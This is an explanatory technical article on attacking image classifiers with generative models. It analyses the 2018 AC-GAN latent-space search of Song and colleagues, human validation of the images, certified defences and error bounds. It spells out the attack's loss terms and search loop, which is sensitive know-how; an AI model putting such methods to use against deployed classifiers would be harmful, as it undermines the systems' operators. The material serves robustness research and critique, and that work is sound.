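# Generative models as a stand-in for the set of legitimate images when attacking image classifiers

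## What counts as a legitimate image, and why attackers use a generator to describe it

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or objects like "bird" and "bicycle". An adversarial example is an image that someone has designed to make the classifier return the wrong class. In most image tasks, human judgement is the only standard for deciding which class is wrong. Attackers therefore need to know which class people would give each new image, but they can rarely ask people every time. One solution is to train a generative model, a neural network that produces new images of a requested class, and to treat whatever it produces for "bicycle" as a picture of a bicycle. The attacker then searches the model's outputs for images that the classifier gets wrong. How well this works depends on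 how closely the outputs match the images that people would accept.

### The small-distance rule

The older method starts from an existing photograph x whose label is known. The attacker may submit any image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small number and the bars stand for some measure of pixel distance. The most common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. For colour photographs the usual limit is ε = 8/255, which means no colour value on the 0 to 255 scale changes by more than 8. A change this small should not turn a cat into a dog, so the attacker gives x′ the same label as x without anyone having to look at it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still describes this as the common structure of the classical work, in which the attacker keeps the change below a limit and succeeds if the prediction flips.

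The rule assumes that no change within distance ε would make people change their minds about what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) stated this assumption and showed that it can fail. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, on which other researchers had trained classifiers to withstand changes as large as 0.3 or 0.4. For a given digit, their program found the nearest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the permitted distance. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of its 100 attempts at ε = 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4, where people who made the changes by hand succeeded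 on 88%. For 87% of test images, one of the classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer after any change within 0.4. It agreed with the labellers on 12% of the handmade images, because the guarantee held and its answer stayed the same when the digit changed.

Attacks can produce invalid images even at the customary limit of ε = 8/255, which is about a thirteenth of 0.4. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier had been trained to resist such changes and was the most robust of its day, but AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, still fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled those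 attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. By this fairly lenient standard, 727 images (27.7%) were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or object. In the rest, they could not make out anything clearly.

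Ratings from three insiders and a language model are weak evidence. The criterion also ignored whether the raters could name the clean version of the same image, and sometimes they could not. The same work's estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set assumes that they would get the other 7,371 images right, which nobody tested. Still, 727 is a large number to dismiss, and there is a reason to expect a result like it. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, a 2022 analysis of attacks in a simplified model of image data, argues that an attack on an ordinary classifier changes features only weakly tied to the true label, so the true label stays the same. A robust classifier relies on the same features as people do, and an attack must change those features to fool it. The 27.7% figure therefore applies to robust classifiers and should not be extended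 to ordinary ones.

Other evidence is more anecdotal. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports showing a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255 and a short list of classes. The audience agreed with the classifier, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that attacks which transfer strongly between models also influence people who have limited time to look. Noticing that an image has been altered is different from mistaking what it shows. Observers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) picked out over 80% of images altered at 8/255, but they may well have known what most of them showed.

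A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a fully adequate one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A distance is aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer than any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

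The small-distance rule also leaves out most of the images an attacker might want to use. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) give the example of an attacker who can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but can also make a new one, in a different font and a smaller size, that drivers recognise at once but a classifier does not. A photograph of the new sign need not be close to any photograph in a test set.

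### Legitimate images, the oracle and the classifier

To cover such cases Song and colleagues drop the starting photograph from the definition. Let I be the set of all digital images under consideration, and let O be the subset of legitimate images, those that people recognise and confidently assign to one of K classes. The oracle o is the function that gives each image in O its true label. The target classifier f, the model under attack, assigns one of the same K labels to every image in I. An **unrestricted adversarial example** is then any member of

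A_u = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

The two functions have different domains. The classifier f must return a class for any image, even television static, while o has no value there. A confident "ostrich" for static is therefore a flaw in the classifier, but not an adversarial example in this sense. Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction by defining the oracle for all images and adding a "garbage class" for those that nobody could label.

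The older kind of adversarial example fits in as a special case. Let T be a set of labelled test images. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an x in O for which some x′ in T satisfies

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

The inequality does not guarantee the next condition, o(x′) = o(x). Many of the images that failed the check by Bartoldson and colleagues stayed within ε but broke this condition. When the raters and the classifier gave an image the same wrong animal label, o(x) = f(x), so the image was not an adversarial example even though it had been counted as a successful attack.

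Nobody can write the oracle down as a formula. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defined it as the decision process that produces the true labels, which in image tasks is often a group of human annotators. In practice, the boundary of O therefore depends on a voting rule. Song and colleagues took the majority of five crowd workers, who could also choose "N/A"; Tramèr and colleagues required more than 70% agreement; others have required unanimity. A stricter rule makes O smaller, so it contains fewer classifier errors, and those errors are harder to dispute.

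The term is not settled either. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) require that the attacker derive the adversarial image from a reference image, that people would give both images the same label, and that people rate the result as hardly more modified than real images. They deliberately exclude images made from scratch, because two of these conditions make no sense without an original. Their definition suits attacks that recolour or retouch a photograph, but only the wider definition is useful to an attacker who has no photograph to start from.

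### The ideal generator

A_u is easy to define and hard to search, since nobody has a list of O. The proposal of Song and colleagues is to train a list. A generator g takes a latent code z, which is a vector of random numbers, and an intended class y, and returns an image g(z, y). The range of the generator is the set of all images that it can output. Song and colleagues call the generator ideal if two things hold:

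- its range is exactly O, that is, O = { g(z, y) : all z, all y };
- every output shows what it should, that is, o(g(z, y)) = y.

Given both, the attacker no longer needs the oracle. An image g(z, y) is an unrestricted adversarial example exactly when f(g(z, y)) ≠ y, and a computer can check that inequality as many times as needed. The attacker also doesn't have to choose z at random. Because the generator and classifier are both differentiable, the attacker can compute how to change z to make the wrong class more probable. Song and colleagues did this with one type of GAN and had people check the resulting images afterwards.

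Three families of generator account for nearly all such attacks.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and learns to score them differently, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. To control what the image shows, designers also give the generator the intended class, and some add an auxiliary classifier that penalises outputs of the wrong class. GANs produce sharp images with little compute, but they are known for leaving out whole kinds of images, because training penalises the generator immediately for an unconvincing image and much less for a kind of image it never produces.

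A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns by compressing and rebuilding. An encoder maps each training image x to a small cloud of latent codes q(z|x), and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from a code drawn from that cloud. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The expectation rewards faithful reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the cloud differs from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal, and keeps the codes in the region sampled during generation. To generate an image, one draws z from p(z) and runs only the decoder. Because a VAE is trained to reconstruct every training image, it is less likely than a GAN to leave out a kind of image altogether. But its images are blurry because the decoder averages over details that the code does not fix, and a blurred 4 can look like a 9.

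Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise n to give x_t = a_t·x₀ + b_t·n, where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as the step number t rises, until almost none of the image is left. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict n. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of tens or hundreds of steps. The class label, or the written prompt in text-to-image models, is an input at every step, and an attacker can also intervene at every step. Diffusion models are slower than GANs but generally cover more of the training data, and they have replaced GANs for most purposes.

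### A set is not a distribution

All three families are trained on a sample of images to match the probability distribution behind it, which covers both which images occur and how often. O is a set, so how often an image occurs doesn't affect whether it belongs. A photograph of a bicycle dangling upside down from a crane is as legitimate as one of a bicycle against a wall, even if only one training photograph in a million looks like it. A generator that matched the distribution perfectly would produce such an image about once in a million draws, so an attacker who drew ten thousand images would very likely never see one.

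Some legitimate images have zero probability under the data distribution. Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that people agree on labels for many inputs that could never appear in the training or test set, because those sets are cleaned and standardised selections, and because things like adversarial noise do not occur in nature. So even a perfect model of the distribution describes O incompletely.

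In any case, a GAN's range cannot exactly equal O. If the latent code z has 100 numbers, the outputs for one class form a surface of at most 100 dimensions. The surface sits inside a space with one dimension per colour value, or 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Adding faint noise to a legitimate image in any of those 3,072 directions leaves it legitimate, but almost all of the resulting images lie off the surface.

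An attacker who uses an optimiser to search over z, instead of sampling it at random, can reach latent codes that random sampling would almost never produce. This lets the attacker explore more of the generator's range, but the generator was trained on few such codes, so its outputs for them are less likely to show the intended class.

### False finds and missing images

The ideal-generator assumption fails in two largely independent ways. A **generator label error** is an output that people would not assign to the intended class, because it shows either another class or nothing recognisable. A **coverage gap** is a set of legitimate images that the generator cannot produce or almost never produces.

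Label errors can make most of an attack's apparent successes false, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images and 2% of them, 200, show the wrong class. Assume the target classifier labels those 200 by what they actually show, so if the intended class was 3 but the generator drew a 5, the classifier predicts 5. It misclassifies 1% of the remaining 9,800, or 98 images. The attacker keeps every image whose prediction differs from the intended class, which gives 298 images, but 200 of them (67%) are not classifier errors.

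Now improve the classifier so that it errs on only 0.1% of the correct images. It makes about 10 real errors, the 200 false ones stay where they are, and about 95% of the finds are false. In general, if the generator errs at rate r and the classifier at rate e, the false share is

r / ( r + (1 − r)·e ),

which approaches 1 as e falls. The better the classifier, the worse the evidence against it. To bring the false share down to a tenth with e at 1%, the generator could get only about one image in 900 wrong.

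The assumption about how the classifier labels the bad images matters somewhat. If it sometimes answers 3 when the generator was asked for a 3 but drew a 5, the attacker unknowingly discards a real error. If it answers 8, he keeps the image, which does belong to A_u, though not for the reason he thinks. The example also assumes that images are sampled at random. A search for disagreement between f and y will find both classifier errors and generator errors, in proportions that can't be calculated from the error rates. The attacker can still tell them apart by having people look at the images he keeps, which in the example means checking 298 images rather than 10,000.

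Gaps in the generator's coverage do little harm to an attack. An attacker who has found 98 real errors still has them, and at worst has missed some that were easier to find. The gaps matter more to someone who wants to argue that a classifier is robust. If he tests it on the 9,800 correct images and finds no mistakes, he has good evidence that the error rate is low on the kind of images the generator tends to make, but none about the dangling bicycle. Checking labels by hand does not help, because nobody can label an image that was never produced. Label errors also distort his measurement, but in the opposite direction, by making the classifier look worse than it is. In the original example, it appears to fail on almost 3% of images when its true error rate is 1%.

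The small-distance rule has the same two faults, label errors and a coverage gap. The label errors are the 727 images that no longer showed what they should, and the gap is every legitimate image further than ε from a test photograph, including the manufactured stop sign. Song and colleagues show that an attack much like the standard ones is a special case of their own, in which the "generator" only returns stored test images plus a little noise. A trained generator gives a broader description of O, but one has to ask how many wrong labels come with it.

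### A contest with human judges

Another approach is to use no stand-in and have people judge each image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would work this way. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and would publish its code and weights. Attackers could submit any picture. The public announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), mentions photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. At least three human raters would examine each submission, which would count only if all of them were certain that it showed either a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The object had to be complete and unobstructed, fill at least half of the image, and be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a painting. A single confident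 mistake on an image that counted would break the defence. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images. The first classifier to survive 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

Under these rules, if a generator gets an image's label wrong, the attacker has one submission rejected. A gap in one generator's coverage also matters less, because a rival can submit photographs instead. People had to review every attack, so each team could submit at most ten a day. The raters' instructions also made the contest's version of O much narrower than the set of pictures in which people can recognise a bird.

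The organisers started with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% against all three. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing the full contest, according to a copy of the project page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The last repository change recorded in the index is from September 2020, and the page still describes the contest as upcoming.

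## Searching the latent space of a GAN: the 2018 AC-GAN attack

The planned contest would have had people judge every submitted image. Earlier the same year, Song and colleagues had a program search the generator's outputs and asked people to judge only the images that had already fooled the classifier. The search uses three networks: the generator g, the target classifier f, and an auxiliary classifier c, which is a by-product of training the generator.

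### The generator and its auxiliary classifier

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, introduced the AC-GAN. Its generator receives a class label y along with the random numbers z, and its discriminator has two outputs: the probability that an image is real, and a probability for each class. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, calls the second output the class head. It is the auxiliary classifier that gives the AC-GAN its name. Training uses two quantities:

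L_S = E[log P(real | real image)] + E[log P(fake | generated image)]

L_C = E[log P(y | real image of class y)] + E[log P(y | image generated for class y)]

The discriminator maximises L_S + L_C and the generator maximises L_C − L_S. Their objectives therefore conflict over whether an image looks real, but both increase when its class is easier to recognise.

Song and colleagues used a later variant, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. Its discriminator d returns a score instead of a probability, and a penalty stops that score from changing too steeply between real and generated images. The generator minimises

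−E[ d(g(z, y)) ] − E[ log c(y | g(z, y)) ].

(The published formula has a plus sign before the second term. This must be a slip, since it would reward the generator for drawing the wrong class.)

As a side effect, the second term rewards images that c classifies easily and discourages images near the border between two classes, even if people write such digits. *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, by Shu, Bui and Ermon, showed this on MNIST. Shu and Ermon also worked on the attack. Their AC-GAN favoured 1s drawn as plain strokes over 1s with serifs, which look a little like 2s. Its digits got an Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, of 9.94, higher than the 9.80 for real digits.

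Later analyses also find that the AC-GAN loss biases the generator. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) argues that the loss can narrow the range of images within each class even when the overall mix of images is right. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) shows that training c on generated images as well as real ones does not remove the problem, and *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) gives two examples in which the Wasserstein version provably learns a biased distribution. The bias helps an attacker because the generator draws the wrong class less often, but it also hurts because the generator draws fewer of the legitimate images that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

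### Easy tasks, and more data than the classifier had

AC-GANs worked well only on simple images. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Odena and colleagues divided the classes among 100 separate AC-GANs. A standard recognition network assigned only 10.1% of the outputs to the intended class, compared with about 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. An attacker who assumed that each output showed its intended class would usually have been wrong.

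Song and colleagues tested the attack on three easier tasks: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier had to sort into female and male). They say they avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because crowd workers would find the labels more ambiguous. This was a sensible way to get clean labels, but it meant testing the attack where the ideal-generator assumption is easiest to meet.

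Song and colleagues also trained the generator on every image available, including the test images, while the classifiers were trained only on the training images. On SVHN, which comes with a large extra set, the generator was trained on 630,420 images and the classifier on 73,257. They justify this by assuming that an attacker can obtain many images. The extra data does not make the labels less reliable, since people checked them afterwards. But some of the classifier's errors may reflect kinds of image that were missing from its training data and present in the generator's.

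### The loss, term by term

The attacker picks an intended class y, which people should see, and a wrong class t, which the classifier should answer. The search then adjusts the latent code z, a vector of m numbers, to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the attacker sets.

**Fooling the target.** The first term is

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y)),

where f(t | x) is the classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class t. The term is about 4.6 when that confidence is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker replaces t with whichever wrong class currently has the highest confidence. Song and colleagues call this version untargeted.

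**Staying near the start.** Each search starts from a random code z⁰, and the second term charges for moving away from it:

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0 ).

Each number in the code can move by up to ε without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the extra distance. On MNIST ε was 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the random numbers. With λ₁ = 100, moving every number 0.01 beyond ε raises the loss as much as a drop in the classifier's confidence in the wrong class from 50% to 18%.

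Song and colleagues included this term to make the results more varied, because without it the search might end at the same image every time. It should also help keep the label correct, because it holds the search near codes like those the generator was trained on.

**Keeping the intended class.** The third term is

L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)),

which is small when the auxiliary classifier recognises the intended class. Song and colleagues hypothesise that c and f make relatively unrelated mistakes, so that an image that fools f would still get an honest reading from c. They do not test this, and there is reason for doubt, because both networks learn from largely the same data. A search that lowers L₂ may also end at an image that c itself gets wrong. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, raise a related objection: the approval of c cannot guarantee that an image looks realistic to people,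 so human checks are still needed.

Song and colleagues set λ₂, the weight on this third term, to 0 for every MNIST attack and to 100 for SVHN and CelebA. So in all the MNIST results against certified defences, only the generator and the pull towards z⁰ kept the image in its class. They don't compare attacks with and without the term, so their results don't show whether it helps.

### The search loop

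The procedure for one image is short:

1. Draw z⁰ at random and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate g(z, y), compute L, and move z a small step in the direction that lowers it: z ← z − α ∂L/∂z, where α is the step size.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment.
4. Give the final image to f. If f answers with the wrong class, keep the image. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1 with a new z⁰.

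The number of restarts has no limit. The test in step 4 uses only f, so an image passes even if c or a person would classify it as a different digit. The loop also runs all its steps even after the image fools f, so L₀ keeps altering an image that is already good enough. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, identified the same fault in a simple sum of losses they had considered for their own attack, and replaced that sum with a loss whose reward shrinks once the classifier is wrong.

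Running hundreds of steps per image is slow. Dunn and colleagues trained a generator to produce misclassified images directly, and claim their method is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the previous state of the art. Step 2 also requires the gradients of f, so the attacker needs a full copy of the target classifier. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) removed that requirement by searching the latent space of StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator, using only a limited number of queries to the target.

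### Added pixel noise, and the ordinary attack as a special case

To widen the generator's range, Song and colleagues let the search add a little noise to the generated image:

g(z, τ, y) = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

Here τ has one entry per pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than ε_attack, which was 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA and 0.3 on MNIST. Song and colleagues expect small noise not to change an image's label, but the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues show that this is far from certain at 0.3. The reported results do not depend on this assumption, because people labelled the noisy images too.

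The same formula yields the ordinary perturbation attack as a special case. Let z be a whole number and let g(z, y) return the z-th test image of class y. Make λ₁ enormous, so that any move away from the starting image z⁰ costs too much, and set λ₂ to zero. Only τ can still change, and the search minimises

−log f( t | x + ε_attack · tanh(τ) ),

where x is a stored test image. This is essentially the objective of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels and keeps each change within the limit. In both attacks the label comes from the starting image. The difference is that a person has labelled the test image, while the label of g(z⁰, y) is only what the generator was asked to draw.

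### How people labelled the images

Song and colleagues sent the images to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw ten images per page, each with a button for every class and an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or fitted no class. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority answer became its true label. As a check, workers labelled real MNIST digits in the same way, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels. Song and colleagues report no such check for SVHN or CelebA.

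All five workers agreed on roughly half of the attack images (about 55% on CelebA), so requiring unanimity would have rejected the rest. Without the same figure for real digits, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from odd images and how much from careless workers.

### What the success rate counts

The table gives the main results in per cent. The first two rows are for certified defences, classifiers that come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. One is from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), and the other is from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Kolter and Wong, 2017). The other three classifiers went through adversarial training, meaning their training included images altered by PGD. The best known of these is the MNIST network of Aleksander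 Madry and colleagues.

| Target classifier | Data | Small-perturbation attack | AC-GAN search | AC-GAN search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | at most 35.0 | 86.6 | not reported |
| Kolter and Wong | MNIST | at most 5.8 | 88.8 | not reported |
| Madry network | MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

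It is tempting to read across a row and conclude that the AC-GAN search fools the Madry network eight times as often as PGD. But the columns measure different things. For a perturbation attack, the success rate is the share of test images for which the attack finds a change that fools the classifier, and images that survive count as failures. In the AC-GAN experiments every image had already fooled the classifier before anyone looked at it, because the loop restarts until one does. The reported figure is the share of those images in which people still saw the intended class:

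success rate = P( o(x) = y | the search returned x ).

In the terms of the earlier false-finds example, this percentage is one minus the false share. It measures how far one can trust an image that the search returns, but not how many tries the search took. Two classifiers could both score 87% even if one was fooled on the first try and the other only after 2,000 restarts. Song and colleagues do not report the number of restarts, so the table cannot show which classifier is more robust. The Kolter and Wong network's score of 88.8%, for example, does not mean it is weaker than the network that scored 86.6%. They do warn that the PGD figures for the adversarially trained models are not directly comparable, but the only reason they give is that those attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes.

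An agreement rate of 85% to 90% makes the intended labels fairly trustworthy. Dunn and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They sampled digits from a conditional GAN without any search and kept those that a certified network of Wong and Kolter misclassified. People gave the intended label to only 66% of these. The generator and labelling procedure were different, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the search. Still, a search that stays close to its starting code does not seem to produce more mislabelled images than plain sampling does. Song and colleagues also argue mathematically that the classifier should fail before the generator does, under assumptions they call strong.

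### The digit 1

For the certified defences, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit and counted any wrong answer from the classifier as a success. The attack did much worse on the digit 1 than the averages suggest. Among images meant to be a 1, people saw a 1 in only 48.3% of those that fooled the classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues, and in 57.3% of those that fooled Kolter and Wong's. The other nine digits averaged about 91% and 92%, and the next worst was 7, at around 81%. The digit 1 makes up a tenth of the images but almost two fifths of those in which people did not see the intended digit.

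Song and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is that the AC-GAN tends to draw plain strokes. If classifiers rarely get a plain vertical stroke wrong, the search has few true errors to find among the 1s, and most of the misclassified images it finds will no longer be 1s. This would match the false-finds example, where a better classifier leads to a higher share of false finds. But Song and colleagues don't report the classifiers' error rates by digit, so this explanation is a guess.

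Whatever the cause, the overall figure is a poor guide to the results for a single class. An attacker who wanted a 1 that the first certified network misread would have succeeded only about half the time. Because λ₂ was zero, the one term in the loss meant to prevent such failures had no effect.

### Why the certificates still hold

A certificate of this kind covers one labelled image x at a time. It guarantees that

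f(x̃) = y for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where y is the true label of x. Raghunathan and colleagues obtain it for networks with one hidden layer by computing an upper limit on how far any permitted change could raise a wrong class's score above the right one. If the limit is below zero, no attack can succeed on that image. Their MNIST network gets 4.2% of unaltered test images wrong, and at most 35% under any attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.1. Kolter and Wong take all the outputs that the network could give within the permitted distance, enclose them in a larger set that is easier to analyse, and check that the right class wins everywhere in it. That gave 1.80% error on unaltered images and at most 5.82% under attack.

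An image that the AC-GAN generates from scratch is usually far from any test image, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Song and colleagues did not measure the distances, but Dunn and colleagues measured them for ten of their own generated digits, chosen because they looked similar to the training set. The smallest distance they found to a training image was 0.838 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than eight times the certified limit of 0.1. To refute the certificate, an attacker would need a misclassified image within that limit of a certified one, and the proof shows that no such image exists. Song and colleagues accordingly write that their result does not mean the defence is broken. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, had called the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked them to state more explicitly that it was not a fair evaluation of the defences.

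The attack undermines the broader belief that a classifier with a low certified error is reliable on handwritten digits in general, which neither certificate guarantees. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the pixel limit as a commonly used proxy for imperceptible change, and Kolter and Wong mention that a network can give the same answer everywhere around an image and still be wrong. An AC-GAN image that the network misclassifies could therefore have a certificate of stability, which would guarantee that the network gives the same wrong answer for every image within the pixel limit.

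The adversarially trained models have no certificate, only a record of resisting known attacks. The Madry network resisted them well, but PGD fooled the SVHN model on 59.9% of images. Song and colleagues ran the targeted version of their attack against these three models, with 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong class. CelebA has only two pairs, or about 200 images, which is too few to tell whether noise caused the result to fall from 91.1% to 86.7%.

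### Trying the images on other classifiers

The transfer experiment avoids the problem with the success rate. Song and colleagues took the MNIST images that had fooled the Madry network, removed those that people had rejected, and tested other classifiers on the rest. The search had not selected these images to fool the other classifiers, and people had confirmed the labels, so the results are ordinary error rates on legitimate images.

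| Classifier (error in %) | Real digits | AC-GAN images | AC-GAN images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry architecture, ordinary training | 0.5 | 4.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7 | 7.3 | 26.2 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.6 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 4.2 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Kolter and Wong | 1.8 | 15.7 | 37.0 |

Without noise, the ordinary classifiers misclassified at most 8% of the images. Even a network with the target's architecture but no adversarial training misclassified only 4.9%. Most of these digits were hard for the Madry network in particular, not for classifiers generally. The two certified networks did much worse, misclassifying 22.9% and 15.7%, although they also made more mistakes on real digits.

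The images behind the highest figure, 37.0%, carry noise of up to 0.3, but the Kolter and Wong certificate covers only 0.1. Part of that result therefore comes from an ordinary large pixel perturbation, and the 15.7% without noise is better evidence of what the generator contributes. Both figures would matter to an attacker without a copy of the target, who could build images against their own model and expect some of them to fool the target too.

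### Could people spot the generated images?

PGD can also defeat the certified networks if the limit is loose enough. With the limit raised to 0.31, PGD fooled the network of Raghunathan and colleagues 86.0% of the time, close to the AC-GAN attack's 86.6%. Song and colleagues paired each attack image with a real digit and asked people which was synthetic. Guessing would give 50%. People identified the PGD images 92.9% of the time and the AC-GAN images 76.8% of the time. For the Kolter and Wong network, with the PGD limit at 0.2, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%.

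The AC-GAN images were thus harder to spot, but people still recognised them in more than three cases out of four. Another reviewer of Song and colleagues doubted the comparison meant much. MNIST digits have a plain black background, which strong PGD noise turns an obvious, fuzzy grey, even though the digit remains easy to read. The reviewer thought the AC-GAN digits looked distorted too, and suggested a richer dataset such as CIFAR, where a noisy background would stand out less. The two attacks are also only loosely matched, because 86.0% is the share of PGD images that fooled the classifier, while 86.6% is the share of AC-GAN images that kept their class.

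### Training against the attack

None of the five classifiers had seen generated digits during training. The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the comparison with certified defences also thought it more natural to train a classifier on the attack's own images than on PGD images. Dunn and colleagues later tried this, and the classifier soon learned to resist the AC-GAN search. The generator stays fixed throughout the attack, so every search draws on the same range of images, and a defender with a copy of the generator can produce as many as needed for training.

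## Mathematical arguments about classifier errors on generated images

The defence by Dunn and colleagues dealt with only one fixed generator. Two arguments from 2018 are about the broader question of whether any classifier could avoid errors on generated images. Song and colleagues argue that a search over latent codes succeeds because many small changes add up. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make the stronger claim that if images come from a smooth generator, then for every possible classifier, most images are close to one that it labels differently.

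### Small steps in every latent coordinate

The first argument extends an older explanation of pixel attacks. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score s(x). If the score is nearly linear, s(x) ≈ w·x + b, an attacker can move each of the n pixel values by ε in whichever direction helps, and the score changes by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. Song and colleagues write this as εn, which implicitly assumes that the average |wᵢ| is 1. εn is large for a large enough image, however small ε is.

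They then treat the generator and classifier as a single function of the latent code. If s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g, the same trick changes the score by about εm, where m is the number of latent coordinates. They assume the generator is ideal, so the new image still shows class y and a changed answer is a real error. They also assume that f is right at every starting code z⁰. This must mean only the codes that random sampling usually produces, because the step also ends at a latent code, and if f were right at every code there would be no errors to find.

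Whether εm is large depends on how far the scores usually are from zero. As an illustration, suppose m = 128 (the paper doesn't give the size of its codes), the weights have size 1, and ε = 0.1, as in the MNIST search. The step then changes the score by 12.8. The standard deviation of the score across random codes is √128, or about 11.3, so the step is about 1.13 standard deviations. If the classifier gets 1% of the generator's images wrong, the average image is 2.33 standard deviations from the threshold, and the step doesn't flip it. But the step raises the share of images that are wrong or can be made wrong from 1% to about 12%, which is enough for an attacker who can restart as often as he likes.

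All this assumes that the score is close to linear in z, which Song and colleagues do not test.

### Would the classifier fail before the generator?

With an imperfect generator, the same step might change what the image shows. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely to be at fault, because it is the more sensitive of the two networks. Their Proposition 1 concerns a random matrix W with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K in absolute value. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

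4εK √( m (m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm.

With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a generator that turns 128 numbers into a 784-pixel MNIST image and a classifier that turns those pixels into ten scores give the following:

| Network | Inputs m | Outputs n | Square-root term | εKm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 128 | 784 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Classifier | 784 | 10 | 82.9 | 78.4 | 161.3 |

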